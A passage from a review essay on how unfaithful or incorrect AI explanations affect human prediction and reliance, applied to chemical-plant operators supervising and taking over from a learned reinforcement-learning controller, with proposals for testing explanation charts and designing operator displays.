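### Predicting a system from partly wrong heatmaps

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how people's predictions worsen as explanations become less correct. They showed 200 people curves made of 200 points. Each curve was a random wiggle with a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, added at a random place. The supposed AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the added one by eye. A heatmap marked the region that determined the class but did not show the class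 itself, so people still had to look at the curve there.

Baer and colleagues used no actual AI in this experiment. They took the classes from the rule that generated the curves and drew the heatmaps from the known positions of the features, so they could set the heatmaps' correctness exactly. Depending on the group, 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the marked region overlapped the true one, and the rest covered the adjacent stretch of curve. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5.

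| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the system clearly less accurately with 70 or 55 per cent correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones. Accuracy hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of .10 or more, equivalent to two extra errors in 20 predictions. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which the heatmaps no longer help people predict the system and further errors make little difference.

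The results don't show where the threshold is, because the step from 100 to 85 per cent was inconclusive. The estimated loss was .066, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017, so the true effect could be a serious loss or nothing at all.

The evidence for a threshold is also weaker than it looks. Mean accuracy fell almost steadily, by .066 from 100 to 85 per cent and by .081 from 85 to 70 per cent. At 70 per cent it was .544, barely better than guessing, so it had almost no room to fall further. A gradual decline that stops once people are guessing would produce the same four averages.

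The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. With 70 or 55 per cent correct heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. The main effect of lower correctness was that fewer people worked out how to use the heatmap at all.

I find it a little surprising that a 70 per cent correct heatmap helped so little, because the marked region was only 9 points out of place. Even at 55 per cent it was out by 13 or 14 points, so it still included the middle of the 30-point feature. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have applied it fairly often, but the participants had to learn the rule from the same misplaced heatmaps, and they may have failed to do so. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their results don't show whether a bad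 heatmap is worse than none.

Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could state the rule. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 stated it correctly, nine described a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern. Some people may have known more than they could put into words, but good predictions do not guarantee a correct understanding, as reactor controllers A and B showed.

People's ratings were a poor guide to their understanding. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent correct heatmaps, 40 and 37 per cent agreed, although their predictions were little better than guesses. Ratings correlated moderately with prediction accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (.28 to .43, depending on the question), but the correlations were mostly close to zero otherwise. Within the group with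 fully correct heatmaps, ratings correlated with accuracy only among those who predicted well, although splitting the group left subgroups of just 23 and 28 people. Towers and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with SARFA maps.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied what happens when a system's answer is right and only its explanation is wrong. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. Everyone classified six pictures alone, then twelve more, then another six alone. For the middle twelve, one group had no help, one saw the system's answers, one saw the answers with right explanations, and one saw the answers with wrong explanations. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones mentioned only features visible in the picture,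 but those features belonged to a different style from the one in the answer.

People given wrong explanations classified the twelve pictures less accurately because the explanations led them to reject the system's answers, which were always right. Every error in the three groups with help was therefore a case of underreliance.

People who had seen wrong explanations still did worse on the last six pictures, which they classified without help, and gave worse descriptions of the three styles. They had apparently learned the false features, even though everyone had read a correct description of each style at the start and could look it up again during the main task. People took about 15 minutes on average to complete the whole study and were not tested again later, so the study shows only that the harm lasted at least a few minutes after the explanations stopped.

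Cabitza and Natali (2024) also paired right answers to logic puzzles with misleading explanations, and report that the explanations influenced people's decisions. They call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI).

Morrison and colleagues tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers and explanations. Their 136 participants identified twelve birds, first alone and then with a system's answer and explanation. Each combination was used for three birds, so the system's answers were wrong half the time. An opening test divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84 per cent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 per cent. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, wrong explanations made participants less accurate, particularly non-experts.

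In these studies, a "wrong" explanation is wrong about birds or buildings, which is different from being unfaithful to the system. Half of Morrison and colleagues' participants were shown, as an explanation, the three training pictures most similar to the bird by the network's own features. The researchers counted the explanation as wrong if at least two of the pictures showed a different species from the one the system named. In one case, the system correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the pictures showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. This may be an accurate report of which pictures were similar by the network's features, and a useful warning about the network. In another case, the system mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three pictures showed Tennessee warblers. This explanation also counted as wrong, although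 it would have led an attentive person to the right answer.

### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

People with professional training can also be misled. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images for which a system suggested a finding such as pneumonia. Twenty images came with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The system was right in 70 per cent of cases. Three experienced radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, again without considering whether it was faithful to the network.

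Averaged over all the cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to people's accuracy, because gains and losses cancelled out. A good explanation helped when the system was right but could mislead people when it was wrong. A poor explanation tended to do the opposite. With saliency maps, accuracy was 4.9 points lower when a right answer came with a poor explanation or a wrong answer came with a good one.

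Participants agreed with the system more readily when it gave written explanations, even poor ones. They were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with saliency maps when a right answer came with a poor explanation, but 6.2 points less accurate when the system was wrong. If the text for a wrong answer contained a fair amount of correct clinical information, participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the answer than if they had seen no explanation. Combining text with a map reduced this overreliance.

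Even so, the participants preferred the written explanations. They also thought the system with saliency maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A poor explanation can alert an expert to a wrong answer, but a method that gives a plausible reason for every decision removes that clue.

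### Plausible reasons for random answers

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested an extreme version of such a method. They told 162 people that a machine-learning system could estimate stroke risk, predict rain or judge whether water was safe to drink. The system actually chose its answers at random, and the researchers picked cases so that exactly half the answers were right. They also picked cases hard to judge, so that people could not easily spot the errors.

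Half of the explanation types described similar cases in the data. For example, the system supposedly predicted a low stroke risk because 86 per cent of people with similar values had a low risk. The others listed readings that, if different, would supposedly have reversed the system's answer. Sadeghi and colleagues call the information in the explanations misleading but not fabricated. That is fair for the first type, apart from the word "because", but the second type is false, since the system's answer did not depend on any reading.

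Each participant judged eight cases, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer. One group also saw explanations. In the 473 cases where the system's answer differed from the participant's first one, the odds of switching to the system's answer were 2.18 times as high with explanations, though this estimate is rough (confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). With explanations, the estimated chance of switching rose from 71 to 87 per cent among people who had no confidence in their first answer, and from 10 to 14 per cent among the most confident.

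This measures reliance in general, because the analysis does not separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. But if people's own answers are right more than half the time, a random system will be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree with it, so extra switching to its answers should make them less accurate on average.

Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, more likely to say they trusted the system, and more willing to let it label the remaining data alone. Agreement between the system and the person had a much larger effect on confidence than explanations did. When the system's random answer matched the person's own, the odds of a higher confidence rating were almost ten times as high, compared with about twice as high when the system gave an explanation.

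This is the clearest evidence that unfaithful explanations can increase reliance on a useless system. The other group saw no explanations, so the result doesn't show that unfaithful explanations are more persuasive than faithful ones. Presumably few people would have switched if they had read a faithful explanation, since they would have learned that the system picked its answer at random.

### Diagnosing anomalies with a more or less accurate aid

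In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), Dutta, Josan and colleagues had 30 people diagnose anomalies with an AI aid, a task much closer to an operator's work than identifying birds. They divided the participants into three groups, whose aid had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the aid's recommendations and one without. The researchers recorded how many diagnoses were correct and how long they took, and used surveys to measure trust, confidence, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on.

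People performed better with explanations and had higher trust, confidence and situation awareness, which is more encouraging than most of the results above. The aid's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness. If people trust an inaccurate aid as much as an accurate one, explanations that raise trust are hazardous whenever the aid is inaccurate.

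However, the study had only about ten people per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference in trust. Each person also used an aid with only one accuracy level and had nothing to compare it with. The experiment varied how often the recommendations were right, so it gives no direct evidence about how people respond to a right recommendation with a wrong explanation.

### Explanations that make checking easy

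Explanations often fail to help people catch a system's mistakes. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that a system's predictions tended to make people's decisions more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations helped further. People could tell to some extent when the system was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

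Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that such results depended on how hard an explanation is to check. If checking it takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well accept the AI's answer. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some groups it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

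In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance. Solving such a maze is hard, but following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), it was no better than having no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In a final version for the largest mazes, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. (A system that could mark its own illegal moves could also have avoided them.)

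So explanations can reduce overreliance. But the maze is a special case, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the system found it. People could check the answer without knowing whether the path was faithful to the system's reasoning.

A bar chart of sensor attributions does not provide such proof. If the chart attributes a valve's closing to a pressure sensor, the operator can check that sensor and still not know whether closing the valve was right. A forecast of the reactor temperature over the next ten minutes would be more like the highlighted path, because the operator could compare it with the readings as they arrive.

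### How much of an explanation people read

Many people hardly look at explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with a system's suggestion. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the important facts about the student highlighted in a table, drawn as a bar chart or described in text. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that case missed it. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the system's suggestion and its explanation.

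The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, in which the system's suggestion matched everybody's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. They generally took only about half as long when the suggestion matched their own answer as when it didn't. But they were not careless about the task, as their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent alone to 72.3 per cent with the system. That was still no better than the system's own accuracy of about 73 per cent.

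When the system's suggestion differed from their first answer, people switched to it 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. They could therefore tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but the rates depended a lot on the explanation and on whether people had experience with AI.

| Participants | Explanation | Switched when the system was wrong | Switched when the system was right |
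|---|---|---|---|
| All | All types and none | 34% | 48% |
| No experience with AI | Text | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Experience with AI | Text | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Experience with AI | Bar chart | 59.0% | 53.0% |

With a written explanation, people without AI experience followed the system about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with experience were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones with text, but with a bar chart they followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones. Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences between groups for statistical significance, so the exact figures are unreliable.

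They note that all the formats presented the same kind of information, and that text and bar charts made people much more likely to switch than no explanation did. But text and bar charts were tested in a second round of the study, which used a different system. In the first round, the researchers had fixed the system's suggestions in advance and worked backwards from them to produce the highlighting. Some of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from the change of system.

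If people only skim explanations, an error in one bar of a chart may not affect them much, and a more faithful chart may not help them much. Seeing a chart may still make them more willing to accept the answer, just as plausible reasons made people more willing to accept random answers.

### Which results should apply to trained operators

None of these experiments gave people faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same trained model and then measured how often they followed its mistakes. Baer and colleagues varied how faithful the explanations were, but they used a simulated system and measured only people's predictions. The experiments on reliance mostly varied whether the explanations were correct about the subject matter, or whether people saw an explanation at all. Any conclusion about operators therefore has to combine evidence from different kinds of study.

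Operators are likely to skim a controller's explanations, because its actions will usually be what they expect, and people read explanations least when the system's answer matches their own. They will probably also rely too much on fluent written reasons, since Kayser and colleagues found that people with medical training did. If a plant adds written explanations to its controller, operators will probably like them and agree with the controller more often, including when it is wrong.

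Baer and colleagues' accuracy figures are less likely to apply to operators, because they designed the task so that nobody could use prior knowledge. An operator knows that a hot reactor needs more coolant and may notice a chart that contradicts this. The smaller harm to bird experts also supports this view. But this knowledge protects operators only from implausible charts. If a controller opens the coolant valve because of a faulty level sensor and the chart shows reactor temperature as the reason, the chart will look sensible to an expert.

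The lasting harm that Spitzer and colleagues found is probably most serious for trainees, who are still learning how the plant works, since experienced operators have other sources of that knowledge. But when a plant installs a learned controller, everyone there is new to it, and its explanations may be their main source of information about it. Wrong explanations could therefore give the whole shift the same false idea of how the controller works.

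Operators also get more feedback than most of these participants did. Sadeghi and colleagues' participants judged only eight cases each and were not told that the answers were random. An operator who works with a controller for months should notice if it often makes bad decisions. Wrong explanations are much harder to notice, because a plant can run well for months even if the chart shown beside every action is false.

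The percentages should not be applied to a control room. In the experiments on overreliance, the systems were typically wrong in 20 to 50 per cent of cases, far more often than any controller a plant would keep in service. People may pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. The participants also had to enter an answer every time, whereas a learned controller keeps acting until someone stops it, so an operator can overrely on it by doing nothing. Experiments with control-room operators are a better guide to how often operators do this.

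## Operators who take over a plant from a learned controller

Long before anyone ran a plant with reinforcement learning, engineers knew that automatic control makes it harder for operators to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, mostly with examples from process plants. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often including emergencies. Operators must then do the hardest part of the job without the practice they used to get from the easier work.

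### What automation takes away

Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the process swings around its target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a valve and when. After a long period of only monitoring, a formerly expert operator may control the plant like a beginner. If the temperature then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the last valve movement. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong.

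Operators who take over also need to know what the process has been doing. People who control a plant by hand have a picture of its recent past and likely future, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly does not have that time. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also takes time to build, because people acquire it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

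Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is too late to correct. Suppose deposits build up in a reactor's cooling jacket, so the coolant removes less heat. The controller opens the coolant valve a little further each day, which keeps the temperature on target until the valve is fully open. The temperature then starts to climb, and an operator who takes over at that point has no cooling in reserve.

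Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find the point of disagreement. A neural network policy does not meet this condition. With an unfaithful post-hoc explanation, the operator traces the decision back through steps the controller never took, although the short reason beside every action makes the condition seem met.

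### Where a learned controller takes the plant

An ordinary automatic loop holds a reading near a value that engineers have chosen and operators know well. A learned controller may move the plant to whatever state has the highest predicted return. Since the reward is mostly based on money and operating limits, that state may be closer to a limit than a cautious person would go. Yokogawa's controller at the Fadhili gas plant saves steam and needs far less intervention from operators. Because the plant uses noticeably less steam, it is probably running in a different state from the one its operators used to maintain by hand, and they now get little practice controlling it in that state.

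The way such controllers learn suggests that they may bring the plant into states that operators find unfamiliar, but nobody has measured how unfamiliar those states are in this setting. The unfamiliarity should matter less if engineers let the controller adjust the plant only within a narrow range.

Explanations are probably least reliable in the states where operators have the least experience. Shapley values depend on plant records, and records from before the learned controller was installed contain few examples of the states it tends to keep the plant in. Engineers have also had less data from those states to check the simulator against. Tests on a random sample of recorded inputs mostly cover ordinary operation.

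### From a wrong chart to a wrong action

The two reactor controllers show how this could lead to a bad decision. Controller A opens the coolant valve by 2·x1 and controller B by 5·x1 − 3·x2, where x1 is the reactor temperature and x2 the jacket temperature. In normal operation the temperatures are equal, and a chart of conditional Shapley values shows equal credit for the two temperatures under both controllers. When both readings are 1, the values are (1, 1).

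The bars in this chart are shares of a single action. An operator who has watched it for months might instead read them as weights, so that each unit on either sensor opens the valve by 1. The operator is partly at fault, but the chart is easy to misread this way, and nothing in normal operation contradicts the mistake.

| Reactor, x1 | Jacket, x2 | Valve movement the operator expects | Controller A | Controller B |
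|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The operator may watch the wrong sensor. Equal bars suggest that both temperatures deserve equal attention, but controller A ignores the jacket temperature. If the reactor sensor reads half a unit too low, A opens the valve by 1 less than it should and B by 2.5 less. The operator would expect the valve to be off by only 0.5, and so would underestimate how much that sensor matters.

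The chart may also lead the operator to leave the controller on too long. Suppose controller B is running the plant and both actual temperatures are 1, but a faulty jacket sensor reads 1.5. B then opens the valve by only 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, a quarter of its usual response. If the readings normally have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are about 0.28 for the reactor and 0.23 for the jacket. The operator sees two short bars, both in the direction of opening, and can't tell that the jacket reading is keeping the valve from opening further. Meanwhile the reactor gets hotter, leaving less time to work out what is happening. Marginal values would be 5 and −4.5, which would show the operator that the jacket reading is the one to check.

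Operators can also make the opposite mistake and take over needlessly. When colder coolant lowers the jacket reading to 0 while the reactor is still at 1, controller B opens the valve by 5. The operator expected it to open by 1, so this looks like a malfunction. If the reactor does need that much coolant, switching B off replaces a good controller with an operator who is out of practice. Operators may not need much encouragement to take over. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, they ran the process by hand at night unless managers stayed to watch.

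Finally, the operator may continue by hand with a rule that the controller never used. Adding the two temperatures works perfectly in normal operation, which makes the rule more convincing. But as colder coolant cools the jacket, an operator following the rule closes the valve, although the reactor is still warm. When the jacket is at −1, the valve is back in its usual position. No real operator would calculate this sum, but one who has learned to give the two temperatures equal weight may move the valve in roughly the same way.

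None of the experiments described below had people take over from a reinforcement-learning controller while researchers varied how faithful its explanations were. The claim that a wrong chart would lead to a bad takeover is therefore an inference. Evidence from control rooms bears on some of the steps in between, and part of it suggests that operators would ignore the chart.

### Operators with explanations of a forecast

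In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 14 control-room operators, eight from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. A neural network predicted how much copper the mine's flotation process would recover, or how much lignin would remain in the mill's pulp, but it did not control either plant. A dashboard showed how much weight the network gave to each sensor and to each moment in the recent past. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to use the explanations to point to where the line would go.

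Only two of seven operators in one group and two of six in the other relied on the explanations. (These group sizes do not match the eight and six who took part.) Those four had shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. The others looked at the sensors they normally use and predicted the process. This was reasonable, since predicting the process is their job, but a correct answer therefore didn't show that they understood the network. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including cases in which the forecast is wrong, so that someone who predicts the process well will not also predict the network by coincidence. A test with a learned controller would need the same precaution.

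Ignoring the explanations would have protected these operators from any that were wrong, but it would also have left them unable to anticipate a controller that does not behave as an operator would.

Operators who do use explanations can misread them. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that, in interviews from the same study, operators who knew less about AI commonly took the important sensors to be causes of the forecast change. This reading is natural because they think of the plant in terms of causes and effects, but it left some of them puzzled that the past lignin level was important for forecasting the lignin level. It could also lead an operator to adjust the wrong variable by hand after a takeover.

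Some operators mistook the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts for the range the plant should run in. A few believed the network could change the process directly by adjusting chemicals. Designers of a real learned controller therefore can't assume that everyone on the shift knows which system on the screen is moving the valves and which only provides information.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that explanations can increase trust by using the variables that operators consider essential, even if the model does not rely on them. This would be bad advice for a learned controller. A chart that lists the sensors operators prefer, regardless of which ones the policy uses, is likely to be plausible but unfaithful, and the extra trust would be undeserved.

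Both studies were part of EXPLAIN, a European research project. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends evaluating an AI system and its explanations separately. Designers see them as two systems, but operators often don't. Operators may therefore believe a wrong chart because the controller has a good record, or distrust a good controller because one chart is obviously wrong.

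The guidebook also describes a dashboard that explains unusual readings in a power plant. Users rated its display of each sensor's importance as the most helpful feature, because it could guide a field operator to a fault. This is the most direct evidence that a wrong attribution would waste time, since people at the plant intend to send somebody where the chart indicates.

### Recovering a simulated plant with AI advice

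The closest experiments to a takeover are in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), in which 47 chemical-engineering students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In another, a temperature controller failed, a second alarm followed, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating. Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

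Everyone could read procedures on a screen, and about half also had an AI adviser with two parts. A probability model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and selected the relevant steps. A reinforcement-learning agent then suggested an exact valve setting. The screen showed this setting only if it fell within an interval calculated by the probability model. Otherwise, it showed only the interval.

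The group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and had fewer alarms. The plant's final outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues report these results as averages on a scale from 0 to 1, so the size of the differences in minutes or degrees is hard to judge.

The adviser's effect on situation awareness is unclear, because the paper's results and discussion report that people with the adviser had lower situation awareness, while its abstract and conclusion report an increase. The detailed results deserve more weight, and they fit Bainbridge's argument. She wrote that people who follow advice respond more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. These students were faster with advice, but they had been trained for under an hour, so they had no earlier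 skills to rely on.

The adviser helped less when there were more alarms. Participants followed its settings less accurately and reported a higher workload. For the overheating reactor, the agent's recommended cooling kept rising and falling, which a computer can do easily but a person with a mouse cannot. Operators may therefore be able to read a controller's action but not reproduce it. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation of such a policy, the operator would still need a simpler way to keep the plant safe by hand.

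The experiment did not vary whether the advice or its reasons were correct. Participants who found the adviser easier to understand tended to score higher on one measure of situation awareness, but this does not show whether they had understood it correctly.

A larger version of the experiment, with 92 people and four different interfaces, gives a better idea of when people use such advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed that many participants with the AI adviser preferred the ordinary procedures on the screen. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to go through the procedures. Others tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. (The 47 students were probably two of the four groups in this experiment, so the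 two papers are not independent evidence.)

I think the most worrying result in these studies is that some participants saved the AI for emergencies. An operator who turns to the explanations only in an emergency would not have time to check them, and nobody is likely to have tested them in those states.

Operators might not pay much attention to a chart in a crisis. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none managed to. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

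### What may protect operators from a wrong chart

Operators have plenty of information besides the explanation. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues observed and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish pulp mills. When the lignin level drifts, operators plot the related variables together and look for anything unusual in the last eight hours or so. If that isn't enough, they search back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation and check which actions worked. An operator who does this has a good chance of noticing when a chart attributes the drift to the wrong sensor.

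The researchers built this habit into a prototype. It displayed the importance of each sensor and the five most similar past situations in which the lignin measure had stayed between 27 and 32, close to the target of 30. The five operators who tried it preferred having both kinds of explanation to having either alone, but they had trouble judging how similar the past cases were to the present one. Knowing the degree of similarity would be especially valuable with a learned controller, because even the closest case on record may be very different from the present one.

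Well-designed alarms help too. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 participants rated how well the interface helped them tell urgent alarms from minor ones. In the first scenario, people whose alarms were colour-coded by priority gave average ratings of 4.3 to 4.4, compared with 2.8 for people whose alarms were all white. Adding the AI adviser made no significant difference to how people rated the support they got from the procedures, but they weren't rating the adviser itself, so this doesn't show that it was useless. The results do suggest that a plant with confusing alarms should fix them before buying a system to explain its controller.

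Procedures may protect operators even when the instruments are wrong. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, had two licensed operators work as a crew in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The analysis covered six runs in which the reactor lost coolant. In four of them, some indicators falsely showed normal conditions, as they might after a cyber-attack. The plant stayed safe in all six runs, and the false readings made no significant difference to the operators' workload or to how they rated their own performance.

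The operators noticed that some indicators didn't fit, and once joked that it could be a cyber-attack. On the first day they tried to work out what was wrong, but then they went back to their normal practice. They explained that their job was to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis comes afterwards. Operators who can make the plant safe without knowing why something happened are much less vulnerable to a wrong explanation of it.

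This evidence is encouraging but very thin, because one crew of two people cannot show that false readings do no harm. The runs with true readings came first, when the operators were still looking for the right panels, so the comparison may have hidden some of the damage. Automatic safety systems also helped the crew. Adams and colleagues falsified readings, whereas an unfaithful explanation gives the wrong reason for an action but leaves every reading correct, so the operator has no faulty instrument to find. A chemical plant may also lack a written procedure for the unusual states that a learned controller steers toward.

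Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking it, and concludes that experts are less prone to it than novices but not immune. In one study it cites, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below normal, which was not significantly different from the drop without them. In a flight simulator, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would never do so. Operators who sincerely promise to treat a chart with caution may likewise fail to do so during a takeover.

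### What to test before a chart goes on the screen

Engineers can start with the tests that take the least effort. If a chart stays the same when they randomise the policy's output layer, they should probably discard the explanation method, or at least find out why the chart didn't change. Even if the method passes, they need to test it further before displaying its charts to operators, by changing the state of a plant simulator and checking whether the controller responds as the chart implies, including the direction and rough size of the valve movement.

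The choice of operating points matters more than the total number of tests. Thousands of successful predictions in normal operation could not distinguish controller A from controller B. The tests should include at least these situations:

- states where the learned controller now keeps the plant but earlier operators seldom did;
- states where readings that normally move together have separated, for example after a change in the coolant supply;
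- sensors that are stuck, drifting or missing;
- the approach to alarm limits, and the minutes before any past takeover.

Each group needs its own pass rate, because an average over all of them would mostly describe normal operation. If a chart is right in all of n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. That is about 10 per cent after 30 tests and 1 per cent after 300. A simulator can supply 300 cases fairly easily if it is accurate in those states. Where it isn't, the engineers have no pass rate to report.

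These tests would establish whether the chart is faithful enough, but not how operators use it. Researchers could study that on the simulators that plants already use for training. One group would have a chart that had passed the tests, another a chart from a different controller, and a third no chart. The controller would work properly in most runs and fail in a few, after long quiet periods like those of a real shift. The researchers could record which instrument the operators checked first, how long they took to switch off a failing controller, how often they switched off a sound one, and how far the temperature strayed while they ran the plant by hand. These measurements correspond to the four errors. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a wrong chart is worse than none.

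### What the screen should admit

A chart's label should state what the chart explains, such as why the valve opened or why the expected return fell, because an operator in a hurry won't look it up. The label should also warn that the bars are not settings to copy. If the chart uses conditional Shapley values, it also needs a note that a sensor can get credit even if the controller doesn't use it. I doubt that any wording would make this clear to an operator late at night, so it would be better to show these charts only to engineers.

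The most useful warning for operators is that the plant has left the region where the chart was tested. Software can measure how far the current readings are from the nearest tested state and, past some limit, replace the chart with a message such as "No tested explanation for this state". The Turin and Dublin adviser already did something similar when it withheld an exact valve setting that fell outside the expected interval. Operators may complain that the chart disappears when they most want it, but without it they will at least go back to the trends. The limit also needs testing, because a combination of readings can be new even when each reading is normal. For example, neither temperature is unusual by itself when the reactor is at 1 and the jacket is at 0.

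The screen should also report on the controller and the chart separately, because operators tend to treat them as one. A short temperature forecast would also be useful if the screen shows its uncertainty and notes that it is valid only if the controller stays on. After a takeover, the forecast and the chart should disappear, since they describe a controller that no longer runs the plant. The trends and alarms should stay and should not depend on the explanation software. Bainbridge reports a similar suggestion to wire the displays of the main process information directly and use software only for the detail.

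On-screen warnings alone will not be enough. Stein reports that training reduces automation bias more when people experience deliberate failures than when they are only told that failures can happen. Simulator training should therefore show operators some wrong charts, including ones that look sensible. Bainbridge also recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. With a learned controller, that practice should start from the states where the controller now keeps the plant, because a real takeover will begin there.
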